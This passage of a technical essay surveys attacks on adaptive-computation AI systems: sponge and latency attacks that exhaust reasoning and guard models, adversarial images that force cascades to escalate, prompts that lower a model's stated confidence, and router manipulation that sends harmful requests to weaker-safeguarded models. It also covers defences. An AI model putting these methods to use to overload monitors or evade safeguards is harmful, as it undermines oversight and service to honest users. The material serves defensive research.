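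Permanent exclusion makes false alarms more serious because the server loses all of the client's later updates, not just the current one, as it would under InteFL's Multi-Krum, which excludes clients for only one round. If honest scores followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of them would be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 20 clients over 20 rounds, the server would raise two or three false alarms among 400 scores if the scores varied independently from round to round. A hospital with unusual data would be at greater risk than this estimate implies, because it would look unusual in every round.

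The server could gather more evidence before excluding a client. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* describes a rule called Zeno, which tests each update on a small set of trusted data and favors those that reduce the loss. This could keep an unusual hospital in the training process if its update improves the model. But the trusted data would have to include cases of the rare disease, and someone would have to collect them without undermining the privacy that led the hospitals to choose federated learning.

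### Whether robust aggregation is metacognition

Chuprov and colleagues treat the clients' training as the object level and the server as the meta level. The server monitors the updates and exercises control by accepting, rejecting or reweighting them. They write the new weights as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{L}(\theta),\phi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\phi$ contains indicators such as distances between clients, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the monitoring function. This formula is too general to settle the matter. Plain averaging also fits it, with an $\mathcal{M}$ that ignores the distances.

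The six rules in the comparison table differ in how much monitoring they do. A trimmed mean discards the same share of values in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking, so it is closer to the rule that stops every computation after ten seconds. Krum assesses each update, but it measures how unusual the update is, not how much it helps the model learn. The trust score and the PID rule go further by keeping a record of each client and using it to decide who takes part. Zeno is the closest to monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense because it estimates whether learning is going well.

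Chuprov and colleagues also describe self-adaptation, in which the server would tighten its threshold when it detected a coordinated attack. In their case study, they varied the threshold between runs, so they did not test whether the server could adjust it usefully by itself.

Engineers developed Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the geometric median to defend against faulty or hostile clients, without drawing on any theory of metacognition. The case study compares these defenses with the group's own rule, and its results don't depend on calling that rule metacognitive. A better test of the metacognitive proposal would copy the staged design of Anthropic's classifiers. The server could run a check that needs little computation on every update and use a trusted dataset only for the suspicious ones. Researchers could then compare its accuracy, use of computing resources and treatment of unusual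 honest clients with those of a server that applied the same test to every update.

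## Attacks on the monitor and on the compute budget

A network that runs the same layers on every input does the same amount of computation each time. An attacker may be able to make it answer wrongly, but can't make one answer use more computation than another. A system that varies its computation usually bases the amount on the input itself, so anyone who can shape the input can try to influence how much computation the system uses.

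The cascade whose models use 1 and 20 units of compute normally averages 7 units per case. If an attacker forces every case to escalate, the average rises to $1+20=21$, which is three times the usual amount and slightly more than the large model uses alone. An attacker who controls a share $\varphi$ of the traffic raises the average to $7+14\varphi$, so the cascade still uses less compute than the large model alone until about 93% of the traffic is hostile.

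Capacity would run out much sooner. Suppose the operator has enough large-model capacity for 400 of every 1,000 cases and normally uses 300. If a fraction $\varphi$ of the cases is hostile, escalations rise by $700\varphi$, so the large model would reach capacity once hostile cases made up about 14% of the traffic.

### Making a system work too hard

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks in which a single request of ordinary size causes a disproportionate amount of computation, whereas traditional denial-of-service attacks flood a server with requests. Limits on the number or size of requests don't stop these single-request attacks. They may also leave the answer unchanged, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy could miss them.

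In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a model use as much time or energy as possible. According to Gu and colleagues, these inputs often increased language models' time and energy use about 30-fold, and they raised one cloud translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image classifiers was much weaker. A later study could not reproduce the original results and found that energy use increased by at most about 3%.

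Attacks on early exit made networks do the computation that the method was meant to save. DeepSloth, one of the first, reduced the benefit of early exit by 90–100%. When the network was split between a device and a cloud server, the attack made the device send at least 96% of inputs to the server.

Reasoning models give attackers more to work with, because the length of their reasoning can vary so widely. The survey collects these results from separate studies:

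| Target | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Reasoning model that receives a hostile prompt | 6–7 times as many tokens in one study, 50–100 times in another |
| Reasoning model that reads hostile public content | Up to 46 times as much reasoning, with answers still right |
| Agent that calls outside tools | Up to 658 times the cost per request |
| Guard model that reasons about what it checks | 13–63 times as many tokens, up to 148 times the delay |

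Each study used its own baseline, so the figures don't show which attack is worst. The figures also depend on the system's settings. If ordinary answers take 500 tokens and the output limit is 10,000, an attack that always reaches the limit makes answers 20 times longer. Halving the limit would reduce that to 10 times. The delays can still be long in practice. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), one prompt kept the public web version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning for over ten minutes, and another for over thirteen.

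The guard model in the last row is itself a monitor, and one hostile document could tie it up for every agent that shared it. The effect on the whole system depends on how much of the total time the guard normally takes. If a stage takes a share $f$ of the time and an attack makes it $A$ times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

$$1+f(A-1)$$

If a guard normally takes 5% of a system's running time, making the guard 148 times slower would make the whole system about eight times slower. A probe would be a much less attractive target because it does a small, fixed amount of work per token.

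Detecting these attacks has not worked well so far. The prompts in *ReasoningBomb* evaded three kinds of detector 98.4% to 99.8% of the time. The paper suggests that providers search for such prompts themselves, store answers to the ones they find, and train models to reason more briefly on similar requests. These measures would help most against attacks that resemble known ones.

A hard limit on tokens works whether or not the system detects the attack. Prompting or training a model to be brief lowers its average token use but doesn't guarantee a maximum. The behavior that De Sabbata and colleagues trained into their models has the same limitation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* that most published remedies for overlong reasoning aim to improve efficiency in ordinary use, and that few address attackers.

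A limit also has to apply before the heavy computation. In one test on software that tracks objects in video, capping how many objects entered the matching stage reduced that stage's time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. A cap on the results leaving the stage would have protected only later stages. While a language model generates text, the two kinds of cap are the same, because each output token takes one step to produce.

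Hard token limits affect honest users with difficult questions. Suppose most questions take 2,000 tokens and a few take 20,000. A limit of 20,000 lets an attacker use ten times the ordinary amount. A limit of 8,000 reduces this to four times, but it cuts off the difficult questions that adaptive reasoning is supposed to help with.

### A cascade under attack

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a cascade with compute demands similar to those in the example. A small image classifier on a device takes 1.3 milliseconds, and a larger one in the cloud takes 27.4. The device escalates an image to the cloud when the probabilities of its top two labels are too close. Slightly altering the images raised the share escalated from 46.3% to 99.9%, with no increase in the number of requests. The cloud model's accuracy also fell, from 90.6% on the original images to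 82.4% on the altered ones.

The small model's confidence was well calibrated on ordinary images, with a calibration error of 0.023. This did not protect the model from attack, because calibration on ordinary inputs does not measure how reliable the confidence is on inputs that someone has altered to change it.

Honest users suffer because they share the cloud model. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is

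$$\frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and $\rho$ is the share of its capacity in use. The cloud server could handle about 36.5 requests per second. If 50 images arrive at the devices each second and the devices escalate 46%, the server is 63% busy and the average wait is about 47 milliseconds. If 43% of the images were hostile, the server would be 95% busy and the wait would be about half a second. The server's work would increase by half, but the wait would be about eleven times as long.

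The researchers simulated a more realistic queue that turns requests away when it is full. In their main simulation, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users, which only 1% of requests exceed, rose about tenfold. Under other assumptions about when requests arrive, it rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8.

Researchers tried twelve ways of cleaning up images before classification, such as compressing them or adding noise, but all of them failed against an attacker who took them into account. The researchers' own defence, Bounded Escalation, limits escalations from each sender and gives priority to logged-in users, rather than trying to recognize attacks. It can also cap total escalations from users who haven't logged in, because an attacker could get around the individual limits by posing as many senders.

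This total cap reduced the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But honest users who had not logged in then had 52.1% of their escalations refused, up from 2.8%. The small model answered those queries instead, which lowered accuracy across all honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%.

### False confidence and false doubt

Attackers can also target the confidence that a language model states in its answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, did this on three sets of questions, one of them medical. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and ran fewer tests on two larger models. These are the results for an attack that makes small changes to the words of a question:

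| Model | Questions with lowered confidence | Average drop on those questions | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 11.1 points | 13.3% |

Some of these drops may be reasonable, since a question with a missing word can be harder to answer. The effect of irrelevant text in the system prompt is harder to justify. Such text lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 10.3 points across the tests and by 29.5 in the worst case, while random words lowered it by only 0.3 points on average. An attacker who could change the system prompt would affect every later user. Most of the common defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made things worse. All four models are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

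Obadinma and Zhu also tested attacks designed to make a model answer wrongly, without targeting its confidence. Accuracy fell, but confidence fell by at most 5%. This is a failure for a controller, because a useful monitor should become less confident when the model makes more mistakes, though Obadinma and Zhu interpret it as robustness.

False doubt and false confidence cause different kinds of harm. In the earlier example, the system's confidence is 0.95 on 500 questions, 0.70 on 300 and 0.30 on 200, and it loses $c$ points for each wrong answer.

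| Attack | Questions answered | Score, $c=3$ | Score, $c=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| Lowers every confidence below the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the confidence of the last 200 to 0.95 | 700 | 40 | −950 |

False doubt denies users the service, but the score can't fall below 0 if the system abstains. False confidence stops the system from abstaining on the questions where it most needs to, and the damage grows with the penalty for errors. If the system defers instead of abstaining, false doubt can also fill a doctor's queue with cases the system would have answered correctly.

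### Misleading the router

A router usually chooses a model based on the text of a request, so an attacker who can add to that text can try to change the choice. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks with three aims: sending easy requests to an expensive model, sending hard requests to a weak one, and sending harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards. The first two require an attacker who can alter other people's requests on the way to the service, but an ordinary user can attempt the third.

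The four routers tested chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, and normally sent half the requests to each model. The table shows how often an attacker who could see a router's scores changed the router's choice. The first two columns of results are for school mathematics problems.

| Router | To the stronger model | To the weaker model | Harmful requests to the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
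| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Similarity to past questions | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% |

Mathematics problems were the easiest to divert to the stronger model. Zhang and colleagues found that the added text made simple requests look complex to a router. This also helps explain why some attempts to divert requests to the weaker model backfired.

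With the matrix-factorization router, the first attack nearly doubled the use of GPT-4o and raised accuracy from 38% to 57.6%. Users would have no reason to complain about better answers, so the operator might notice the attack only from a higher bill. The second attack lowered accuracy to 15.1%. The third raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer from 42.8% to 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 report of an attack on a commercial system, GPT-5, that diverted harmful requests from its stronger models to a less secure one.

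The RerouteGuard defence is a small classifier that inspects each request before the router does. It compares the request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most comparisons suggest an attack. It detected nearly all the attacks in the main tests and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests on average. It took 0.009 seconds per request, while the routers took 0.04 to 8 seconds.

RerouteGuard's near-perfect detection rate was measured on new examples of the same three attack methods that produced its training data. It also stopped every attack by attackers who knew about it and could see its scores. When attackers had full access to its workings, 26–32% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86–99% with no defence. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the near-perfect rate if an attacker might obtain a copy of the classifier.

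RerouteGuard also misclassified about 4% of genuinely complex questions as attacks. Blocking these would deny service to the users who most need the stronger model. An operator could instead send flagged requests to one fixed, well-protected model. A false alarm would then reduce efficiency somewhat, but the user would still get an answer.

### Operators who abuse abstention

The attacker can also be the organization that runs the system. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model uncertain about them. The model then abstains, and the applicants face a long review that may make them give up.

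The researchers showed that an operator could do this without making the model less accurate. In a test on loan data, they targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it. Its accuracy on the targeted group did not fall either, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

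A calibration audit can detect the change, because the model is right about the targeted group far more often than its confidence suggests. The average calibration error on the loan data rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the error was 0.114 in the confidence range that the operator had targeted. The proposed audit therefore checks each range separately instead of relying on the average.

The operator could still cheat by giving the auditor false confidence scores. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. The operator proves, without revealing its model, that the scores came from the model it committed to and that the calibration error is below a set limit. The proof took 0.42 seconds per person for the loan model but about 333 seconds per image for a larger image model. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 images would take almost four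 days.

The audit works only if its test data includes enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit justifies an investigation but does not prove discrimination.

### What the defences give up

| Defence | What it helps against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Excessive work, whatever its cause | Extra effort on some honest but difficult cases |
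| Separate monitor | Attacks that it recognizes | Computation on every case, plus the cost of false alarms |
| Random checks | Repeated attacks that create false confidence | Extra computation on cases that looked easy |
| Tests by attackers who know the defence | Overconfidence in a weak defence | Computation and staff time before release and after changes |

Capping escalation at 40% of cases would suit the cascade example, because average compute per case could then never exceed $1+0.4\times20=9$. Only 30% of cases escalate in ordinary traffic, so the cap would normally have no effect. If an attack triggered an escalation request for every case, the system might have to choose at random which 40% to escalate. It would then get 81% of cases right instead of 87%, assuming the attack did not change the models' answers.

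A separate monitor helps only if the same attack doesn't fool it too. Zhang and colleagues had their four routers vote on each request, and the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Anthropic's probe and classifier worked better together because they made different mistakes. Running several similar monitors can use a lot of computation and add very little protection.

Randomness is most useful in choosing which cases to check. Adding random noise to the images did not protect the cascade in *GateDrain*, because an attacker can prepare an image that works under many kinds of noise. But an attacker can't influence a random choice of cases. If the example cascade also sent a random 5% of the small model's accepted answers to the large model, average compute per case would rise from 7 to 7.7. In every 10,000 cases, this would check about 350 accepted answers, of which about 35 would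 normally be wrong. If an attack doubled the error rate, about 70 would be wrong, and a reliable checker would reveal the increase, although a single wrong answer would probably still get through.

Tests by informed attackers add no computation when the system is in use, and they can completely change how effective a defence appears, as they did for the twelve image-cleaning methods. Such tests also need to cover the whole system. The survey by Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit the work attackers cause across a whole system. In one test of several linked models with existing safeguards, the operator had to choose between processing almost nothing and discarding 96.7% of the data.
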